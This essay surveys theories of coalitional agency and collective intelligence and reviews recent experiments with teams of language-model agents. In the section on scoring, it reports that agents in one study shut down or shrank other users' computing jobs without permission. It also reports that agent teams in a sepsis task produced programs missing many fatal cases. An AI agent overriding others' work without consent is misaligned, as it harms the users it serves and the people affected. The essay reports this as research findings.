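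Another critic pointed out that he could promise to compensate her if they end up in Boston, which might leave both better off than the fair plan. Garrabrant had deliberately picked a decision so large that he thought compensation wouldn't work well.

### Is the cake a fair example?

Ngo's cake example has drawn a similar reply. If each slice brings less pleasure than the last, a weighted sum does favour sharing. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the square root of the number of slices they get. With equal weights, giving them five slices each produces a total utility of about 4.5, while giving all ten to one person produces about 3.2.

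Even under Ngo's assumptions, Alice and Bob might be glad to join a group that could give one of them everything, if they agree on the weights before they know who will benefit. Suppose a coin flip will decide whose cake is cheaper to make, and their joint budget will buy either 12 slices of the cheaper cake or 8 of the other.

- If they split the budget, each of them gets 6 slices or 4, an average of 5.
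- If they spend it all on whoever's cake is cheaper, each gets 12 slices or none, an average of 6.

A maximiser with equal weights does the second, and both agents expect to gain. In a more general version of this argument, two agents who merge should want a deal that neither can improve for itself without hurting the other, and every such deal maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. At worst, they toss a coin to decide which maximiser to become.

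Ngo accepts the arithmetic but thinks the deal fails when the bargaining is less than ideal. Alice gains by lying about how much her cake costs. Bob has good reason to break the agreement once he learns that his cake is the expensive one. And a friend of Alice's could offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's share of the budget to her. After this exchange, the case against Harsanyi's group rests more on trust than on fairness. A weighted sum can treat people fairly if someone knows their true utilities and will keep to the weights, but Alice has no reason to give Bob that role.

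### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo therefore looks for procedures that are incentive-compatible, meaning that each participant does best by following them honestly. Averaging isn't incentive-compatible, because a participant can gain by exaggerating. Suppose one part of a man wants two hours of exercise a week and another part wants six, and he takes the average, four. If the second part claims to want ten, the average rises to six, the amount it wanted. "I cut, you choose" is a better way to share a cake, because whoever cuts unevenly gets the smaller piece.

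In Ngo's proposal, coalitional agency, an agent consists of subagents that compete and cooperate. Each subagent is a cluster of beliefs and goals that roughly fit together, and it may consist of smaller subagents. The subagents settle each of three kinds of disagreement in a different way.

The subagents settle beliefs in a prediction market. For example, a share might cost 40p and pay £1 if it rains tomorrow. A subagent that puts the chance of rain at 60% expects to make 20p on each share, so it buys, which raises the price. Subagents that predict well get richer and have more influence on later prices.

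The subagents choose actions by auction. Each bids for the right to carry out its plan and collect whatever reward the plan brings, so one that expects a reward of 5 has no reason to bid more. A prediction market wouldn't work here, because it lets people profit from betting on any one step of a plan they expect to succeed, whereas a subagent that wants its plan to succeed needs control over all the steps.

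The subagents decide on values by voting, because no later event could settle a bet over whose values are correct. Ngo favours a random ballot, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This encourages compromise. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each, and each values its own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. If they vote for their favourites, each has an expected value of 0.5. If they both vote for the compromise, each gets 0.7. Ngo admits that a subagent can gain by starting from an extreme position and demanding concessions from the others in return for moderating it.

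In an agent built like this, the market's prices would be beliefs of a sort, and the results of its votes would be goals of a sort. Ngo's main conjecture is that expected-utility maximisers bargaining over how to make decisions together would in many cases arrive at something like this arrangement.

Ngo's earlier post *Coalitional agency* (2024) calls the idea "speculative and vague". It assumes that goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and protect themselves, that the agent wants to make its goals more systematic and has to bargain with the existing ones to do it, and that outside pressure affects the bargaining but doesn't dictate the result. For example, a medieval Christian whose highest goal is to get his soul into heaven might stop believing in souls. He could then drop the goal, or turn it into something like avoiding torture while he is alive, but he can't simply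 keep it as it was, so some bargaining may be necessary.

The most serious difficulty in the post is how to make the subagents' agreements binding. Later subagents may be much cleverer and find the old promises foolish and burdensome. Ngo hopes that each self will see that breaking its predecessors' promises invites its successors to break its own. The woman in Ainslie's example faces the same problem, and she often takes the £60.

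### A committee in which everyone has a veto

In 2019, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth arrived at the idea of subagents by thinking about incomplete preferences. On his reading, the woman who couldn't rank her house by the sea against a flat near her sister is like a committee in which every member has a veto. One member cares about the sea, another cares about her sister, and both like money. The first vetoes any swap of the house for the flat, and the second vetoes the reverse, so she keeps whichever she has. She therefore refuses the estate agent's first offer, and he can't then charge her £500 for swapping back.

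Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can reproduce any cycle-free preferences over a finite list of options, though it may need many members. His favourite example was a financial market. Each trader accepts only the trades that suit him, and what the market will accept depends on how wealth is spread among the traders. So the market can be very hard to exploit without having a utility function of its own.

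This shows that a committee would make the same choices as the woman, but it doesn't show that she contains one. The result also depends mostly on the veto, because subagents that decided by majority vote could have circular preferences, as the company directors did.

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members of such a committee gain by giving up their vetoes. They imagine themselves sharing pizzas, with these utilities:

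| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose on half the evenings they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which is worth an average of 1.5 to John and 2 to David. If both give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which is worth an average of 2 to John and 2.5 to David. In effect, they have traded their mushroom pizzas for pepperoni, which they both prefer.

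When the offers are less balanced, the contract needs some randomness. Suppose the anchovy evenings make up three-quarters of the total. If both give up their vetoes completely, David loses so much anchovy that his average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. So they hold a single draw when they sign the contract. John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with a probability of one-third. Before the draw, they can expect to eat exactly as much anchovy as they would without a contract, and pepperoni in place of all the mushroom, so each is better off by 0.25. Whatever the result of the draw, a single utility function can now represent the pair's choices, though it may have to treat pepperoni and anchovy as equal.

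If the argument works in general, veto committees are unstable and tend to become maximisers, which supports the predictive claim. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that economists could test the argument by trying to make money from it. If a market has no single utility function, its traders are missing out on gains, and someone could charge a fee for drawing up contracts that capture those gains.

They don't offer the argument as a rigorous proof, and they list several gaps in it. The argument requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely, and to think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The second requirement would make sense if a designer or evolution had fixed their preferences in advance, but it is odd for people who make both decisions themselves. One reader added that some trades are irreversible. If John and David are dying on a desert island and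 the rescue boat has room for only one of them, neither can agree to lose now in return for winning next time.

Thornley replied that the gap between signing and trading undermines the argument. If an agent can see that accepting anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, it can accept both, and its preferences can stay incomplete. If it can't see this, it won't notice that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change. This is a good answer when the offers come one after another, but it doesn't cover the evenings above, where John and David gain by giving way on different nights. They need an agreement in advance, as the woman did when a coin decided which homes she could choose from. But an agreement about two toppings falls far short of a complete utility function.

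### Do coalitions last?

Another of Ngo's critics has argued that successful coalitions become single agents. The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms. Some keep it afloat, some sting and others digest, and none can survive alone. They cooperate so closely that we can safely think of the colony as one animal that catches fish. On this view, evolution and engineers turn subagents into parts of a machine with a single purpose. Alternatively, the subagents might choose a leader at random and hand over all their power, which would immediately make the group a maximiser. The critic added that some capable programs have no subagents. A simple chess engine, for example, searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions by a fixed rule.

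Ngo answers that choosing a leader at random is very wasteful. In the square-root version of the cake example, tossing a coin for all ten slices gives Alice and Bob an expected utility of 1.6 each, while sharing them equally gives each 2.2. But a maximiser with equal weights would also share the cake, so the example counts against random leaders and not against maximisers. Ngo grants that one member can take control of a coalition, as dictators sometimes do in countries, but thinks that countries that avoid dictatorship tend to overtake those that don't.

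Ngo allows that the simplest subagents may be maximisers within narrow limits. One that picks up a cup could have a utility of 1 for succeeding within a second, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over. Ngo also expects coalitions to behave like ideal maximisers such as AIXI once an agent can plan in the real world as precisely as the best programs plan in chess. Until then, an agent needs parts that think in different terms. One part may produce a clever and complicated plan, and another may be unable to find the flaw in it but have learned from experience that such plans fail.

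The critic came to think this could be right as a claim about how agents are built, but still saw no reason to expect coalitions to behave differently from agents with one set of beliefs and goals. If they behave the same way, coalitional agency is compatible with the claim that observers can describe intelligent behaviour as maximisation, and mainly concerns agents' internal structure.

### When does pooling leave everyone better off?

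The most mathematical work on the proposal so far is Lee, Kondor and Ngo's *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). They represent a subagent as a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome. The probabilities describe both what the subagent expects and what it wants. This idea comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory that agents act to make their predictions come true. A subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximise the log probability of real text.

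There are two standard ways to pool such lists of probabilities. Linear pooling takes the ordinary average. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities for each option, takes the square root if there are two subagents with equal weights, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose two subagents choosing dinner both strongly favour pizza but disagree about the alternatives.

| | Curry | Salad | Pizza | Expected utility for each subagent |
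|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 on its own | 9% | 1% | 90% | −0.358 |
| Subagent 2 on its own | 1% | 9% | 90% | −0.358 |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.445 |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% | **−0.318** |

The logarithmic pool gives little weight to anything that either subagent dislikes, so it concentrates on what they both like, and both benefit. Lee and colleagues prove that groups of any size can all benefit like this if there are at least three possible outcomes. With only two outcomes, two subagents who disagree can't both benefit. If one gives curry a 60% chance and the other gives it 80%, the logarithmic pool gives it about 71%, so the second subagent gets less of what it favours. Linear pooling never helps one member without hurting another, however many outcomes there are, because it amounts to picking a member at random and letting that member decide.

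Two further results limit what coalitions can achieve. Some groups have members so incompatible that no choice of positive weights benefits them all. When a subagent gains from joining a group, its own parts may still lose. For example, a person's subagent that wants to do well at work might gain from joining a group, while the part of that subagent that wants a good night's sleep loses.

The theorems are valid, but they depend on an unusual standard for being better off. They compare the pool with what a subagent would get if it drew its dinners at random from its own list. If either subagent could maximise its utility instead, it would have pizza every night, for a score of −0.105, and pooling could only make things worse. Nor are the theorems evidence against Harsanyi, because taking logarithms turns the pooled probabilities into a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, plus a constant.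 This group draws outcomes at random, whereas his would always pick the best.

Lee and colleagues also take every subagent's probabilities as given, so they don't address which subagents would lie, and their model contains no markets, auctions or votes. Nobody has yet proved the conjecture that bargaining maximisers would choose to use these methods to make decisions. Ngo has asked for collaborators with strong mathematical skills to help make the conjecture precise.

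## Are groups more intelligent than their members?

People can pool their knowledge and abilities as well as their wishes. A group that does so may solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, whether or not the group is itself an agent. This can happen because averaging many guesses cancels out errors, because members divide up a search and one carries on where another got stuck, or because the rules of an institution, such as a market, produce good results even when the people in it have very little skill. These are separate explanations, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

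### Averaging guesses

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition at a country fair in which 787 people had guessed the weight of an ox. The middle guess was within 1% of the correct weight. The economist Scott Page has popularised a mathematical identity that partly explains why crowds like this one guess so well.

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. The crowd's guess is their average, 105.

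| Guess | Squared distance from the truth (100) | Squared distance from the crowd's guess (105) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 625 |
| 110 | 100 | 25 |
| 125 | 625 | 400 |
| Average | 375 | 350 |

The crowd is wrong by 5, so its squared error is 25, which is exactly 375 − 350. In general,

crowd error = average error − diversity

where diversity is the average squared distance between the members' guesses and the crowd's.

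To prove this, call the truth t, the crowd's guess c and any one member's guess s. Then s − t = (s − c) + (c − t), and squaring both sides gives

(s − t)² = (s − c)² + 2(s − c)(c − t) + (c − t)²

When we average over all the members, the middle term vanishes, because c − t is the same for everyone and the distances s − c average to zero. The average error therefore equals the diversity plus the crowd error.

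Diversity can't be negative, so the crowd is never worse than its average member. This follows from algebra and would hold even if the members guessed by rolling dice, so it isn't evidence of how wise people are. A crowd can still be much worse than its best member. If the person who guessed 80 had said 101, the crowd's guess would be 112, with a squared error of 144, compared with 1 for that person.

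The identity also does not imply that more disagreement makes a crowd more accurate. If the highest guess were 155 instead of 125, diversity would rise from 350 to 950, but the average error would rise from 375 to 1,175 and the crowd error from 25 to 225. The original crowd did well because some members guessed too high and others too low. When everyone makes the same mistake, diversity is zero and the crowd is as wrong as each of its members.

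### Sharing out a search

In 2004 Lu Hong and Page simulated groups that search for a good solution instead of averaging guesses. They placed 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver had three different step lengths between 1 and 12, in a fixed order. One with steps of 3, 7 and 1, for example, checks the point three places ahead and moves there if its value is higher, then tries seven places ahead, then one. It stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value.

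There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 problem-solvers of this kind. Hong and Page ranked them by how well each did alone, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten picked at random. The teams worked as a relay, each member starting where the last had stopped, until nobody could improve on the result. The best ten reached an average value of about 92.6, and the random ten about 94.5. The best problem-solvers tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

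Hong and Page also proved a theorem, often summed up as "diversity trumps ability". For example, suppose the best locksmith can open nine locks out of ten. Ten copies of him can open only the same nine. Three worse locksmiths, who can open locks 1 to 5, 4 to 8 and 8 to 10 respectively, can together open all ten. The theorem assumes that wherever one problem-solver is stuck, somebody in the pool can make progress. If the pool is large enough, a big random team will almost certainly include the people it needs, while a team of the top performers will be filled with copies of the single best one.

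The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial when stated properly, because its assumptions already guarantee that the random team finds the best answer and that the team of copies sometimes doesn't. She also argued that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness in a search, not of the kind of diversity that matters to employers or universities. She criticised people who had cited the mathematics in support of diversity policies.

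I think Thompson is right about the theorem. Real experts aren't copies of one another, and real teams often face problems that none of their members can solve. The simulation is better evidence, but its result depends on the landscape being random. In 2019 the philosopher Patrick Grim and his colleagues reran it on smoother landscapes, where neighbouring points have similar values and skill in one place is useful in another. On these landscapes, teams of the best performers could beat mixed teams. So which kind of team does better depends on the problem.

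### Traders who bid at random

In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the traders in an experimental market with programs that named prices at random. The only restriction was that a buyer couldn't bid more than the goods were worth to it, and a seller couldn't ask for less than its costs. The programs didn't learn, remember or try to make a profit.

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the total gain from trade as a share of the largest possible total. The random traders averaged close to 99%, about the same as human traders in the same markets. Without the budget rule, efficiency was far lower.

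A small market shows why the budget rule matters. Three buyers value an item at £10, £8 and £4, and three sellers have costs of £3, £5 and £9. The total gain is highest, at £18 − £8 = £10, when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. If everyone trades regardless of budget, the total gain is only £22 − £17 = £5. When traders must stay within their budgets, nobody can trade at a loss, so every deal adds to the total gain. Bad matches are still possible but unlikely, because a pair such as the £4 buyer and the £3 seller can agree only if both happen to name prices in the narrow range between £3 and £4.

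So the market's rules can account for much of what economists had credited to the traders' intelligence. But Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that the average price among random traders comes close to the one economic theory predicts only when the supply and demand curves have suitable shapes. In other markets, traders have to learn from earlier prices to get close to the predicted price.

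### A general factor for groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a statistical factor called *g*, for general intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for a similar factor in 699 people working in 192 groups.

In their first study, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed text together. Groups that were good at one task tended to be good at the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A single factor, which they called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next largest for 18%. In a second study of 152 groups with two to five members, the figures were 44% and 20%.

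These percentages are less impressive than they sound. If five tasks all correlate at 0.28 with one another, the main factor must account for (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or 42%, of the variation. Even if the tasks were uncorrelated, it would account for 20%.

More surprisingly, groups' *c* scores were only weakly correlated with their members' average intelligence (0.15 across both studies). In the first study, each group finished by playing draughts against a computer. Its *c* score predicted how well it played, with a correlation of 0.52, whereas its members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.18, which could have been chance. Groups had higher *c* scores if their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26) and if they included more women (0.23), apparently because the women did better on the eyes test. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking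 had lower scores (−0.41). Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c* scores.

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and concluded that the general factor, *c*, explains little of the variation in many group tasks. In Woolley's first study, for example, *c* correlated 0.86 with the visual puzzles but only 0.38 with brainstorming, so it accounted for 74% and 14% of the variation between groups on those tasks. Crede and Howardson also suspected that low effort had inflated the correlations, since a group that doesn't try will do badly at everything. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data don't support this and that their critics had misread some of the evidence.

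Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed the finding about members' intelligence. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups, and that neither taking turns nor having more women helped. If they are right, the group factor is individual intelligence "writ large", as *High-performing teams* puts it.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) collected 19 samples in *g versus c* and found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor, *c*, had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or wholly failed. *Not As Smart As We Think* (Barlow and Dennis, 2016), which studied groups that worked together by computer, was one of the failures. Across the studies that Rowe and colleagues could combine, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks. Members' average IQ correlated at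 only 0.06 in the few studies that measured it, but earlier reviews of group performance had put that figure at 0.28, slightly above the figure for *c*.

The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), supports a general factor of collective intelligence. It combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. How the members worked together was the best predictor of collective intelligence, followed by individual skill and then by who was in the group. Carnegie Mellon University, where Woolley works, describes the way members collaborate as about twice as important as their skill. Using the same data, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) found in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* that a model with three parts (collective memory, attention and reasoning) under the general factor fits best.

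Woolley co-wrote both papers, so they can't replace independent replications. I think that some groups are probably better than others across a range of tasks, but that nobody has convincingly shown how much of this advantage comes from anything other than having clever members.

### When rules make up for a weaker model

With teams of AI agents, researchers can repeat an experiment using identical members. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) gave language models a puzzle with 12 possible answers and divided 16 clue cards among the models acting as workers. A card might, for example, rule out answers K and E. No worker had enough cards to find the answer alone. The workers copied their clues into a fixed format, the system checked each copy against the original card, and a final model answered from the table of clues that passed.

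| How the cards were dealt | Decisive clues that reached the table | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 workers, 2 cards each | 36% | 26% |
| 3 workers, 4 cards each | 76% | 96% |
| 4 workers, 4 different cards each | 100% | 100% |

Llama 3.1 8B with good rules was right 58 percentage points more often than Llama 3.3 70B, a model almost nine times its size, without them. Both had the same cards and the same number of calls. In another test, several reports repeated the same wrong clue. Voting couldn't help because the voters shared the mistake, but checking each report against its source could. The 8B model with these checks beat the 70B model without them by 68 percentage points.

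As in Gode and Sunder's market, these rules reduce how much reasoning the members must do, so a capable enough model may not need them. In three other tests, Han compared working rules with deliberately broken ones. The working rules gave no extra benefit to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the AI company Anthropic, but still helped DeepSeek V3.2 a great deal. These comparisons were small, and the puzzles were artificial, with clues that a program could check exactly.

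### When agents do worse together

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000.

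The program couldn't both catch 95% of sepsis cases and keep to the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting that target meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people and would miss at least half the cases, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models they tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. With the next two models, the gap was about 35 points, and with the remaining two it was 5 or less. But greater capability didn't always widen the gap. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos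 Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Each coder kept to its own part of the program. Teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers allowed for differences in testing, noticing and fixing. This explanation worked less well for the news task.

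Group chats and reviews of one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program.

Those agents had a common task, but the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each served a different user and had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The paper compared, across 77 scenarios, these teams with a single agent that served every user. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

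| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of jobs finished, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | Value of code added in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

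In a fourth setting, where agents placed group orders or bookings, a single agent met one user's particular request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

The reasons varied. When computing teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. With group orders, the request nearly always went to the agent placing the order, but that agent had often placed it before the message arrived. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when their agents could still read shared notes but couldn't message each other (81.0% against 69.5%).

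Changes to instructions or organisation can help teams recover. When every clinic agent had instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish booking before ending a call, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. That is higher than the single agent's 84.3%, but the single agent didn't have those instructions. A lead agent helped in the computing setting but made almost no difference to group orders, where stopping agents from checking out while they had unread messages helped more.

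Teams built from a single model may also lack the diversity in Page's identity. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), similar agents that received the same warning all stayed off the emptier road, which made the group's journeys longer. More than half of the 240 human participants averaged under 60 minutes, but no agent did. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a partial remedy. Groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between services with limited capacity. They left less capacity unused when each agent's input included a different number than when all nine received the same one.

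### Better by whose standard?

Whether a group does better than its members can depend on how researchers score the answers. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 100, 100 and 130. The crowd's guess is their average, 110. Its squared error is 100, while the members' squared errors average 300, so the crowd does better than its average member. But if only an exact answer counts, the crowd is wrong and two of the three members are right.

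The sepsis teams did worse on safety, but a program that treats fewer patients also costs less, so someone who looked only at the hospital's budget would prefer the teams. Srinivasan and colleagues took the single agent's balance between safety and cost as their target, a value judgement that is reasonable when missed cases are fatal. In the computing setting, some models' agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Paliskara and colleagues found that runs with such interference usually scored higher, because the score is the total value of finished work, whether or not anyone agreed to the sacrifice. Gode and Sunder's efficiency measure likewise adds up the gains from trade no matter who gets them.

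A general factor doesn't avoid the problem by summarising many tasks. Each task still needs a score, and when the correlations are as low as 0.28, the ranking of groups will often depend on which tasks the test includes. Different tasks can also call for different ways of working. Woolley explains in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* that groups brainstorm best when their members work fairly independently, whereas a Sudoku with several solutions requires them to fit their numbers together. A habit of constant discussion would therefore help a group with the Sudoku but hinder its brainstorming.

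Animal groups face trade-offs too. The engineer Naomi Leonard and her colleagues found in 2013 that starlings best balance holding the flock together against saving each bird effort by each tracking about seven neighbours. This result depends on counting both, because a score for cohesion alone would leave out the effort of watching more birds.

David Wolpert, who proved the no-free-lunch theorems, and Kagan Tumer made the choice of score explicit. In their work on collectives, which began at NASA in the late 1990s, a designer first specifies a "world utility", G, that rates the behaviour of the whole system. The designer then has to give each agent a private objective such that agents who pursue their own objectives also raise G. One of their solutions is to reward an agent with the difference it makes:

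agent's reward = G with the agent − G without it

The second term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any action that raises its reward raises G by the same amount.

Suppose the guests at a small bar get a total enjoyment of 4 if one person comes, 6 if two come and 3 if three come, divided equally. Two people are already there. A third would get 1 by going and nothing by staying at home, so she goes, and the total falls from 6 to 3. If her reward were instead the change she causes in the total, going would earn her −3 and she would stay at home. The two people already there each add 6 − 4 = 2 to the total, so they would remain at the bar.

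The single objective belongs to the designer, and no member of this collective has to represent G or try to maximise it, just as Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter didn't need a copy of its designer's utility function. Where the members serve different people, as in the clinic, somebody has to decide what G should be before anyone can judge how well the group is doing, and the method doesn't help with that decision. The method also doesn't fully solve the bar problem. If all three people arrive at once, each would raise the total by leaving, but if they all reason this way and leave together, the bar will be empty.

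## How can agents model others who are modelling them?

Whether each person at the bar should leave depends on what the other two will do, and they are trying to predict her choice too. This is mutual modelling, in which agents predict one another and each knows that the others are doing so. It is harder than ordinary forecasting because the other people at the bar may change their plans when they guess hers, whereas reading a weather forecast doesn't change the chance of rain.

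### Two-thirds of the average

Economists study this problem with a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. But the others can work this out too, and if they all guess 33, the best guess is 22. If they all guess 22, the best guess is 15, and so on. The reasoning stops only at 0, because two-thirds of 0 is 0. Everyone guessing 0 is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only her own.

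Few people guess 0. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had students play the game, and their first guesses averaged about 37. In *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999) compared laboratory results with contests in British, Spanish and German newspapers. Guesses that fitted one, two or three steps of reasoning were common everywhere, but 0 was popular only among newspaper readers and game theorists. In the *Financial Times* contest the average was about 19, so readers who reasoned all the way to 0 lost to those who stopped after about three steps and guessed 13.

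The usual explanation is level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps a player takes.

| Level | What the player expects of the others | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since she picks at random | 50 on average |
| 1 | They are all at level 0 | 33.3 |
| 2 | They are all at level 1 | 22.2 |
| 3 | They are all at level 2 | 14.8 |
| 10 | They are all at level 9 | 0.9 |

According to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), people's most common answers are those of levels 1 and 2. A guess of 33 doesn't prove that someone reasoned this way, since the player might just like the number. Some researchers therefore put players in teams and read the messages in which teammates explain their guesses to each other. In examples from *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), a level-1 player expects everyone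 to choose about 50 to 55 and proposes 35. A level-2 player expects some people to just say 90 and others to foresee this and say 60, so she proposes something between 40 and 60.

Level-k players avoid the regress by assuming that everyone else stops thinking sooner than they do. In a room full of level-2 players, each expects an average of 33 and guesses 22. The average is then 22 and the target is two-thirds of that, about 15, so all of them are wrong because none considered that the others might reason as far as they do.

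### Learning from the past

When groups repeat the game, their guesses fall from round to round, but practice alone is not enough to hit the target, because the other players are learning too. Suppose the last average was 36, so a player now guesses two-thirds of that, 24. If everyone else does the same, the new target is 16, and her guess is too high because she based it on the others' previous guesses.

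A standard reinforcement learning agent does more of what has worked and less of what hasn't. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call this kind of learning retrospective. It is sensible if the environment stays the same, but an environment that contains other learners keeps changing, so an agent has to predict how those learners will change, including how they will respond to it.

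In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players can learn to predict one another under a condition known as a grain of truth. Their players meet repeatedly, know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. Each player starts with a list of policies the others might be following and gives each policy a probability. After every round she updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on evidence, and plays whatever is best given her beliefs. The condition is that everyone's list includes the policies the others are actually following, with any probability above zero. If it holds, the players' predictions become accurate and their play comes as close as you like to a Nash equilibrium.

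An agent can learn to predict another even if it gives the true hypothesis only a small probability at first. Suppose Ann gives a 99% chance to the hypothesis that Ben tosses a coin each round, and a 1% chance to the hypothesis that he copies her previous move, which is what he does. A coin would match her previous move only half the time, so every round doubles the odds in favour of copying. After seven rounds its probability is 56%, and after fourteen it is 99.4%. If the true hypothesis starts with probability w, her expected total error is at most log₂(1/w) bits, even if she plays for ever. For Ann that is 6.6 bits, about the error from treating seven certain events as coin tosses. But if she had not included copying among her hypotheses, she would have gone on believing that Ben tossed a coin.

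### Why the truth is so hard to include

Ben was easy to predict because he wasn't trying to predict Ann. Suppose instead that they play matching pennies. Each shows a coin, and Ann wins if the two sides match, while Ben wins if they don't. Both care only about the current round, and both follow deterministic rules. If Ben's rule is on Ann's list, she will eventually predict him and win every round from then on, and the same goes for Ben if her rule is on his list. They can't both win every round, so at least one of them is following a rule that the other never considered.

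In 1997 the economist John Nachbar proved a much more general result, which covers a large class of repeated games between two players. Suppose the lists are rich enough, and each player would learn to predict the other whenever both used policies on the lists. Then neither player's best response is on the other's list, so a player who best responds does something the other hadn't thought possible.

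Adding the missing policy to the list doesn't help. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, if Ann adds Ben's policy to her list, her beliefs change, so her own best policy may change. The new policy may not be on Ben's list. If he adds it, his beliefs and his best policy may change, which would make Ann's list out of date again. They need lists that already contain the best policies of players who use those lists.

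AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has the same problem, although its list covers every environment that a computer program can describe. No program can run AIXI, so an environment containing a second AIXI is not on the first's list, and neither agent is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

The obvious way for one program to predict another is to run a copy of it. If the other program does the same, each copy must run another copy, and neither program ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) presents a mathematical way to avoid this infinite regress.

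Suppose instead that programs can query an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer could. Each question has the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" A program can determine the probability to any precision by trying different values of p. The oracle is called reflective because the programs in the questions may query it too.

An oracle like this seems to invite a version of the liar's paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself is more than 50% likely to output 1. If the program then outputs 0 when the answer is yes and 1 when the answer is no, either answer is wrong.

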